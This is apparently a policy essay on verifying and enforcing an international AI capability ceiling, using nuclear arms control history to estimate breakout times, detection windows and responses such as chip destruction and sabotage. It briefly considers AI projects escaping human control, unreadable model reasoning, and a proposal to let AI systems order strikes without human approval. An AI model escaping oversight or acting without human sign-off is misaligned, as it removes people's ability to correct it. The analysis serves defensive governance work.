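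O'Hanlon would instead plan the end of the agreement in advance. He supports abolition only if countries keep the right and the ability to rebuild a modest arsenal within months. They would keep robust plans and a core of experts, but no stocks of fissile material ready for use. The treaty would specify when a country may rearm, and would let it bring intelligence about a suspected violation to the Security Council before the violation was complete. The United States would also announce that in an extreme case it would rearm even if the Council refused. Rebuilding would then be less of a surprise, but a rival might not believe that the case was extreme enough, and the American reservation would let Washington decide that for itself.

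### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

The ability to rebuild may itself discourage cheating, which was the idea behind both the 1946 American plan and Jonathan Schell's 1984 proposal. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Ford traces the idea through the Cold War and beyond. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1960 that the ability to mobilise industry was especially valuable under an arms control agreement, because a cheater would know it would soon face an arms race. Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for "virtual" arsenals would have kept the parts of a few dozen weapons ready for assembly within days or weeks.

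The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all relied on a weaker version of the idea. They counted on stored warheads, or the capacity to make new ones, as insurance while they reduced deployed weapons. This shows that an ability to rebuild can make cuts easier to accept. But the United States always kept thousands of finished warheads as well, so we can't tell from this policy whether the ability to rebuild is enough by itself.

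South Asia came closer to testing deterrence by rearmament. In 1993 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, said that India and Pakistan could both assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that this was hardly different from having them. India tested on 11 May 1998, which surprised American intelligence, and Pakistan tested on 28 May. Pakistan's known ability to respond did not deter India, so deterrence by rearmament failed in its simplest form. But Pakistan's quick response left India with no lead, and neither country attacked the other's nuclear plants.

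Some advocates of disarmament object to virtual arsenals for another reason. Ford quotes Harald Müller, a German political scientist, who says they would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing full abolition. An AI ceiling would have many more such institutions, since every developer at the ceiling would have the staff and machines to go further and could earn a lot of money by doing so.

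### Whether AI actors would face Schelling's problem

Several AI actors at the same ceiling would be much like Schelling's disarmed powers. Each could break out within months and would know that the others could too, and the first to finish might be able to stop the rest. But an AI breakout would at first take longer than India's few weeks, and the actors would still have nuclear weapons.

Whether the ability to respond deters a breakout depends on how the breakout time compares with the time a rival needs to notice and start its own. Suppose that two actors each have half the world's computing capacity, and that the second starts a month after the first. If the first starts when the ceiling begins, it still has seven and a half months to go when the second starts, so the two can threaten each other, negotiate or agree to stop. Once computing has grown a hundredfold, a breakout takes 26 days,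 so the first actor would finish before the second started and Schell's kind of deterrence would no longer work.

Delays that neither chips nor AI researchers can remove would help preserve it. If the last training runs and tests take three months whatever the actor does, the first actor still has about three months to go when the second starts, even after the hundredfold growth. But an actor that expected its rival to respond would have a reason to shorten those delays.

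Responding in kind is also a worse option in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that rebuilds its bombs regains some protection, but one that responds to an unsafe superintelligence project with another adds a second chance of disaster. If each project has an independent 20% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of the two escapes is 36%. A government that takes this risk seriously may prefer to sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres, which is the pressure to strike first that Schelling feared. Its rival would know this and have a reason to strike first as well.

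Large data centres are hard to defend. American planners spent about two decades making their missiles harder to destroy, mainly by spreading them out so that no single enemy weapon could hit more than one. Schelling objected to storing warheads apart from their missiles because an enemy could disable the force by hitting the warheads, the missiles or the roads between them. A large data centre likewise stops working if an attacker destroys its chips, power supply or cooling, and its location is well known.

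In Schelling's world, nuclear weapons no longer exist, so an attacker would face at most a race to rebuild them. Under an AI ceiling, the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons, and if either bombed the other's data centres, it could start a nuclear war. That risk should discourage a first strike in a false alarm, but it would also protect a real defector, because its rival would hesitate to attack.

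Plan A tries to reduce the problem by making data centres easy for a rival to destroy, which Larsen and colleagues call mutually assured compute destruction. New American data centres would go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones to Canada, so neither country could hold on to its own if the deal failed. Under the 1946 plan, by contrast, each country would have had something to seize. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres can invite seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction in a false alarm. A country with missile submarines can wait out a false alarm because the submarines will survive an attack, but it would have to use a data centre on a rival's border quickly or lose it.

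Friedman's objection is strongest if an actor could finish a breakout in the days before the data centres were destroyed. If a breakout takes months, there is little to gain from rushing to use the data centres, and their vulnerability does discourage defection. Plan A's arrangement and deterrence by response therefore both work best early, when a breakout would take longest. The growth in computing under Plan A would weaken both by shortening that time.

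If four actors have enough chips for a quick breakout, there are six pairs of rivals who might misread each other, and with 30 actors there are 435. Having 30 actors would reduce the reward for striking first, because no single actor could easily disarm the 29 others, but it would also create far more chances for a false alarm.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if that is true, the restraint could still be unstable. Schelling's governments would also prefer that nobody rearmed, but they would race because they could not be sure that nobody was rearming.

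### Plan A's estimates of breakdown and covert projects

Plan A puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline of the deal within ten years at about 50% (Friedman gives 48%). One co-author puts the risk from covert projects over the same period at around 20%, including projects that are only on track to overtake the deal but force the other side to respond. At constant rates, the 50% and 20% estimates equal about 6.7% and 2.2% a year. If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 40%.

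The 50% is a judgement, but the record of great-power treaties roughly supports it. None of four treaties between Washington and Moscow (ABM, INF, START I and New START) ended within ten years of taking effect, but two had begun to degrade by then. The Soviet Union started building the Krasnoyarsk radar about seven years into the ABM Treaty, and New START's inspections stopped in its tenth year because of the pandemic and never resumed. Deals between more hostile and less equal parties ended sooner. The Agreed Framework lasted eight years, and the United States left the JCPOA after less than three. Six agreements are too few to establish a probability, and none of them restrained anything as valuable as superintelligence.

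The co-author ranks breakdown as the larger risk mainly because it is more likely. A covert project would have few chips to work with, and perhaps neither government would attempt a large one. A new leader, a war or a shift in relative power could cause a breakdown in any year, even with good inspections and no hidden chips. Friedman makes a similar point against the whole plan, arguing that monitoring can show whether a state has kept an obligation but not why it should keep accepting one as the balance of power changes.

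A successful covert project would be somewhat worse than a breakdown, because one side would gain a lead while the others were still holding back. The co-author estimates that it would be only about 1.3 times as bad. Weighting the covert risk by 1.3 raises it from 20% to the equivalent of 26%, about half the risk from breakdown. A successful covert project would have to be two and a half times as bad as a breakdown for the two risks to be equal.

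That factor probably shouldn't stay fixed for ten years. If the ceiling breaks down early, the world returns to a race in which a breakout still takes months, and some of the safety research will have been done. Later, when there are far more chips, Forethought estimates that the intelligence explosion after a breakdown would take weeks, and eventually less than a day. A late breakdown could therefore be as bad as a successful covert project.

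The two risks also overlap, because the discovery of a secret programme can lead to an open withdrawal. The United States left the INF Treaty after finding that Russia had cheated, and the Agreed Framework collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secret enrichment. Some of the 50% therefore probably covers cases that begin with a covert project that inspectors find in time. If the discovery ends the agreement, the other side has to decide whether to race.

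## How to set a ceiling so that a breakout is caught in time

Other governments can stop a breakout only if their response takes effect before the actor reaches the finish line. Inspectors first have to detect the violation, and governments then have to agree on a response and carry it out. A ceiling gives enough warning if

T > t_detect + t_decide + t_act

where T is the breakout time and the other terms are the times these steps take. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which detection should come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

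### Nine months against eight and a half

Suppose that inspectors take four months to confirm a violation, governments take three months to agree on a response, and the response takes two months to stop the project, for a total of nine months. In the simple model, an actor with half the world's chips breaks out in eight and a half months, about two weeks before the response would stop it. These delays are illustrative, but they aren't especially pessimistic. The fastest effective response in the nuclear cases, Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor, came about six months after detection, compared with the five months assumed here for agreeing on a response and stopping the project.

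If the actor breaks out openly, other governments may notice on the first day. They then need only five months to respond, which leaves three and a half months to spare. The latest useful time to detect a breakout is always T minus five months. That deadline depends heavily on how many chips the actor has and how many the world has added since the ceiling began.

| Actor's share of the world's chips | Breakout time at the start | Latest useful detection | Breakout time once chips have quadrupled | Latest useful detection |
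|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8.5 months | 3.5 months | 4.2 months | Already too late on day one |
| One quarter | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| One sixteenth | 24 months | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 60 months | 55 months | 30 months | 25 months |

On Plan A's schedule, computing capacity would quadruple in less than a year. After that, better inspections could not provide enough warning of a breakout by the largest actors. Governments would have to respond faster, or the ceiling would have to allow those actors fewer chips or keep them further from completing a breakout.

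Inspectors have longer to catch a covert project, though not as long as its total length suggests. If AI speeds up the research as the project advances, the covert project in the worked example takes 4.7 years. Governments that need five months to respond must find it within four years and three months, by which time it has covered about 70% of the distance. The typical secret nuclear programme went undetected for longer than that, about five years.

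### How the IAEA decides how often to look

The IAEA has faced a version of this problem since the 1970s. It estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb, and then sets a target for how quickly inspectors should notice that some is missing. These are the figures that the IAEA gave in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary:

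| Material | Conversion time | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately cautious because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA kept the same conversion times but defined detection time as the time available for noticing a step towards a bomb, which is closer to the test used here.

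The targets fail that test. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. With a one-month target, a state could therefore finish its parts about three weeks before inspectors noticed. A month is also far too short for diplomacy. Cochran doubted that IAEA staff could even write a report and the agency's board take it to the Security Council in that time. An advisory group proposed the targets in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Inspections were less frequent than the targets implied, because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

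Nuclear inspectors visit most often where the least work remains to make a weapon. By the same rule, inspectors enforcing an AI ceiling would watch the largest data centres continuously and could visit a small company once a year. But inspecting more often doesn't help once the remaining work takes less time than a response. Negotiators then have to reduce what the country or company holds, as the JCPOA did by capping Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

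Inspectors can also miss violations or raise false alarms. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as a "low" one. If each inspection independently has a 20% chance of catching a violation, it takes eleven inspections to raise the overall chance above 90%. That means eleven months with monthly inspections, or eleven weeks with weekly ones. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm probability of up to 5% in its statistical tests. With monthly tests at 60 large data centres, that rate would produce 36 false alarms a year even if nobody cheated. Governments would have to investigate each one before acting, so testing more often can delay their decision even though it speeds up detection.

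### What follows detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms control debates paid too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined how likely it is that the risk of detection alone will fail to deter a violator. To be deterred, a violator must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé made the point in the title of a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

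*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's distinction between restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Iklé described restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even". It deters badly because the violator gains if it gets away with cheating and loses nothing if it is caught.

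A little algebra makes the same point. Let p be the probability that others detect the violation and respond in time, G the violator's gain if they don't, and L its loss if they do. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the response to cheating only restores the previous situation, the penalty L is zero, and cheating has a positive expected gain unless detection and response are certain. If their probability p is 90%, a penalty of just over one ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If p is 30%, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large when the gain is superintelligence.

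If one side violated an AI agreement, the other could resume its own training, but this would only partly restore the balance because the violator would have a head start. The other side could also punish the violator, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips or destroying the ones it has. Iklé warned that governments have to make a "double sacrifice" to punish a violator, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He also doubted that sanctions would last, because the injured country often has other policies it doesn't want to endanger and people elsewhere soon forget the violation.

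Forty years later, Roberts found more reason for hope. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle disputes, which Iklé had not foreseen. But allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Governments also showed little interest in violations that didn't threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little about North Korea, and East Asian members did little about Iraq.

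Lack of interest should be less of a problem with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons, at least among governments that believe superintelligence endangers everyone. Distrust could be more of a problem, because experts may disagree about what a training run was for, and their disagreement would be harder to present to the Security Council than a satellite photograph of a reactor.

### Lowering the ceiling

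One way to pass the test is to lengthen the breakout by setting the ceiling further below the danger. A proposal from September 2026, written in a hurry before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, applies the logic of the JCPOA. Negotiators would choose a level of capability from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, rather than a level that seems safe in itself. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. Because this comes before superintelligence, the ceiling must be lower than if the same breakout time were measured to superintelligence.

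The author wants a large margin because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. A team that aims for a breakout time of three years but overestimates it by a factor of three still has one year, while the same error leaves a team that aims for one year with only four months. In the worked example, if detection and response take nine months, the target breakout time has to be 27 months to allow for a threefold error.

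The ceiling could also move down. Suppose the best permitted system, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone publishes a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority in charge could then order developers to delete Model 8 and go back to Model 7. If someone released the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority could instead reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

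The proposal treats a lower ceiling and a smaller supply of chips as partial substitutes. In its example, a ceiling at GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as a ceiling at the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. The simple model suggests that cutting chips is a poor substitute for lowering the ceiling when the difference in capability is large. Suppose that a lower ceiling doubles the distance to superintelligence from two years to four and halves the speed-up from AI from 4x to 2x. An actor with half the world's chips would then need about 34 months to reach superintelligence instead of 8.5. To get the same breakout time without lowering the ceiling, negotiators would have to cut that actor's chips to one-sixteenth.

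Lowering the ceiling lengthens both open and covert breakouts, and it works even if inspectors are slow. The main drawback is that weaker systems contribute less to alignment research, which is why Plan A sets its ceiling as high as the level of top experts. The author estimated that AI was one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so the two-to-three-year target would probably have required developers to give up models they had already released. The author's instinct was to destroy the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But a government that secretly kept a copy would have an advantage over those that complied. The ceiling also could not go below the best open-weight models, which the author thought were six to eight months behind the leaders.

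Breakout time is also hard to measure. Inspectors can't check compliance with a forecast, so negotiators would have to convert the target into limits on test scores and chip counts, as the JCPOA's negotiators converted a one-year breakout time into limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. They could do that because enrichment follows a known formula. For AI, the inputs are so uncertain that both governments could accept a three-year target and still disagree about whether a given model meets it. It would therefore be safer to set the ceiling low at the start than to rely on lowering it after a leak, when every government would have something to lose and little time to argue.

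### Limiting chips and research

Negotiators can also limit the inputs to a model instead of testing its outputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and control its executive council, and each could verify compliance independently.

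The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The limits are reasonably consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could in principle pass the upper threshold in about half an hour. Such a run would fall far short of superintelligence, but at a site that large the threshold by itself gives almost no warning, so inspectors would have to monitor continuously how the owner used the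 chips.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit this ban is controversial, but without it algorithmic progress would soon undermine the chip limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Sudden advances could be worse, because inspectors might have no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own.

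They think governments could enforce the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Enforcement is plausible for large teams, but much harder for a few people working out an idea on paper. Critics will also dislike any treaty that makes some computer science illegal.

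Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that existing chips make breakout time too short. They accept that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop a violator in time, but they give no breakout time to support this. Their optimism was probably reasonable for the models of late 2025. With five years of normal progress still to go and a speed-up of only 1.2, an actor with half the world's chips would have needed almost six years to break out.

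Restricting only training becomes riskier as models improve. Scher and colleagues warn that if an AI system could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. In preliminary tests in 2026, Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing experiments. A treaty that freezes training but lets anyone use existing models to develop better algorithms would now leave a serious gap.

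Forethought leans towards a milder version, which would stop growth in the number of chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. This avoids the overhang that Plan A builds up. It also keeps more options open, because governments can add data centres later but would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built. However, covert projects can copy software more easily than chips. Extra computing capacity also lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, while smaller, more efficient models might reason in a form that people can't follow. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer overall. Limiting chips is clearly better for warning time, because the breakout times in the table then shorten much more slowly.

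### What inspectors could establish, and how quickly

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to AI arms control in general. They argue that China favours it because China intends to cheat, while American law would make Americans obey. This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on promises, but a weaker one against a treaty that lets each side check the other. It still gives the United States a reason to want ways of checking that don't depend on Chinese cooperation. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop these, and that government and industry build one fully verifiable data centre to test the technology.

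States could eventually verify limits on declared chips in several largely independent ways. They could use security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including through interviews and whistleblowing. With better chip security, chips could also report roughly where they are without inspectors having to visit.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps record what passes between the chips. The operator commits to those records before knowing which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors examine a random sample on isolated machines, so that business secrets don't get out. The evidence could show whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, and whether they ran only approved models. It could also link each piece of work to a particular chip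 and time.

Inspectors can detect unauthorised work by checking a small sample of records. If 1% of the recorded work were unauthorised, a random sample of 300 records would include some of it with 95% probability. Inspectors could draw a new sample every day, so in principle they could detect a large unauthorised run at a monitored site within days, instead of the four months it takes in the worked example.

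The equipment is not ready. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that getting it ready would take another one to two years, and until then inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

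Even with a perfect system, inspectors could establish that a training run was under way but not how capable the finished model would be, which is a reason to define violations by computation and approved methods instead of test scores. They also could not monitor undeclared chips. To find those, they would depend on sales records, electricity use, intelligence and informants, none of which guarantees discovery by a given time. Fast detection is therefore realistic at declared sites. For covert projects, it is safer to assume that detection will take years and to make sure that the projects are too small to finish in that time.

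### Placing plants where seizing them gains little

Another option is to arrange the physical plants so that an actor gains little by seizing them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, proposed this for nuclear energy. It argued that inspectors could not safely police rival national programmes, so it called for an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines, the plants and the stockpiles of fissionable material.

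This would have made violations much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out what each mine was for, as they must when countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Seizing one of the Authority's own plants would also have been "a clear signal of warlike intent", and other countries could have responded using similar plants on their own territory.

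The United States would have kept its own plants during the transition, so it would have been in a good position if the plan had collapsed early. This made it easier to win support for the plan in Washington but harder in Moscow. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations later that year.

The plan also relied partly on denaturing, which means mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with other isotopes of the same element so that the material still works in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Countries could then have run some reactors themselves. By the plan's estimate, a country that diverted the fuel from one of these reactors might have needed two or three years to make a few weapons.

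In April the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists and engineers, again including Oppenheimer, that corrected readers who had taken denaturing for a complete solution. They estimated that building plants to remove the added isotopes and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If the plants already existed, the processing might take only months. They wrote that it would be unwise to rely on denaturing for even a year's delay unless there was good reason to think that no such plants existed.

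Denaturing later proved less effective for plutonium than for uranium. The IAEA now treats nearly all plutonium as directly usable in a bomb, whatever its mix of isotopes, while uranium enriched to less than 20% still needs further enrichment. A similar safeguard is tempting for AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, publicly available systems are supposed to be bad at AI research. Such a restriction gives only as much warning as the time it takes someone to undo it, and nobody should count on that taking a year until researchers have tested the restriction rigorously.

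Plan A applies a similar idea to its data centres in Mongolia and Canada, since a country that tried to seize its own data centres would lose the chips. Forethought describes a further safeguard, in which American chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China telling them to continue, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. One of the plan's co-authors explains that if the sites were far from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, the owner might successfully defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

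The arrangement shortens the time needed to act, possibly to hours, but a breakout would be harder to notice than under the 1946 plan. To seize a nuclear plant, a country would have had to send in troops, which everyone would have noticed. A developer that breaks out under Plan A may only have to run a different program on its own chips, so its rival has to rely on monitoring to detect the breakout.

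Forethought doubts that the rival would act even if it knew about a breakout. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas mutual destruction of chips requires the rival to act even though it would lose its own data centres too. By 2040, Plan A would also have both sides ready to destroy chip factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. A president would then have to choose between wrecking most of the economy and hoping that the other side's project fails.

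The balance of chips makes this harder. Plan A would let each side keep a reserve in proportion to what it had before the deal, about 80% for the United States and 8% for China. In 2040 the planned shares of all computing capacity are 35% and 20%. If everything except the reserves were destroyed, China's capacity would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth of it. China would therefore have good reason to hesitate after an American violation, while the United States would have some reason to want the destruction even if China had not violated the deal.

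Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to catch a false alarm. Governments would also have to trust AI with the decision before they had finished the research meant to make it trustworthy.

Other countries complicate the plan further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be near China, and the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests, and that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over their part in the supply chain. These problems don't make the arrangement useless, at least in its first years.

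### Threatening sabotage

States could also threaten to sabotage a dangerous project without a treaty. A 2025 proposal calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would interfere, perhaps starting by covertly degrading its training runs and going as far as attacking its data centres. According to the proposal, AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* calls the mutual destruction of chips a version of MAIM, but unlike MAIM, Plan A depends on an agreement about where the chips go.

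A government can prepare sabotage in advance and carry it out without waiting for allies or the Security Council, which could cut the time for a decision from three months to weeks. Sabotage can also start with steps much less drastic than bombing, so the threat is easier to believe than a threat to destroy both economies.

But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so MAIM works best against the large, visible data centres that inspectors could watch anyway. Limited sabotage is also close to what Iklé called a restorative measure. If the violator loses only a few months of training, it can try again with better protection, and it has learned how its rival got in. The more damaging options could start a war between nuclear powers.

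Without an agreement on what is forbidden, each side also has to guess what the other will treat as an aggressive bid. A large training run for a commercial product might look like one. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for enforcing a ceiling than for replacing one. Under MIRI's draft, for example, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could disrupt a project if those failed.

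### Settling disputes before they become emergencies

Deciding may be the slowest of the three steps, and Plan A says little about how governments would do it. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

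A critic of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, argues that an agreement is supposed to prevent tests of strength between governments. Countries normally sign treaties to narrow what they must bargain over, and the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to replace tests of strength with procedures. Under Plan A, each government could cripple the other's economy, with no intermediate step between an argument and that outcome. The critic asks whether the plan would regularly produce crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and doubts that either government would sign.

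One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen correctly. The author offered to adopt a better system if anyone proposed one that worked, and argued that openness and the mutual destruction of chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came.

The critic was not persuaded. A government might destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, for example because its own economy depended on them less. There is also no clear signal for the start of an AI breakout. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but the alarm for an AI breakout would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

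A deal without a court could still be better than no deal. The SALT agreements of 1972 had no court either, only a permanent commission where American and Soviet officials discussed complaints. But those officials could take months or years over a dispute, because a disputed radar station would not let either side win the Cold War. Under an AI ceiling with plenty of chips, officials might have only weeks to resolve a dispute.

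Negotiators could save much of that time by borrowing from the 1946 plan and defining violations that can be established without debating purpose. An undeclared cluster above the size limit would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it, as would an unapproved large training run or a refusal to admit inspectors. The treaty could attach a first response to each, such as an immediate halt at the site while inspectors investigate. If the alarm was false, a halt of a few days would do little harm. Disputes over new methods, like the one in the scenario, would still need judgement, but if nobody could use a disputed method until both governments approved it, they could argue without using up the time available to stop a breakout.
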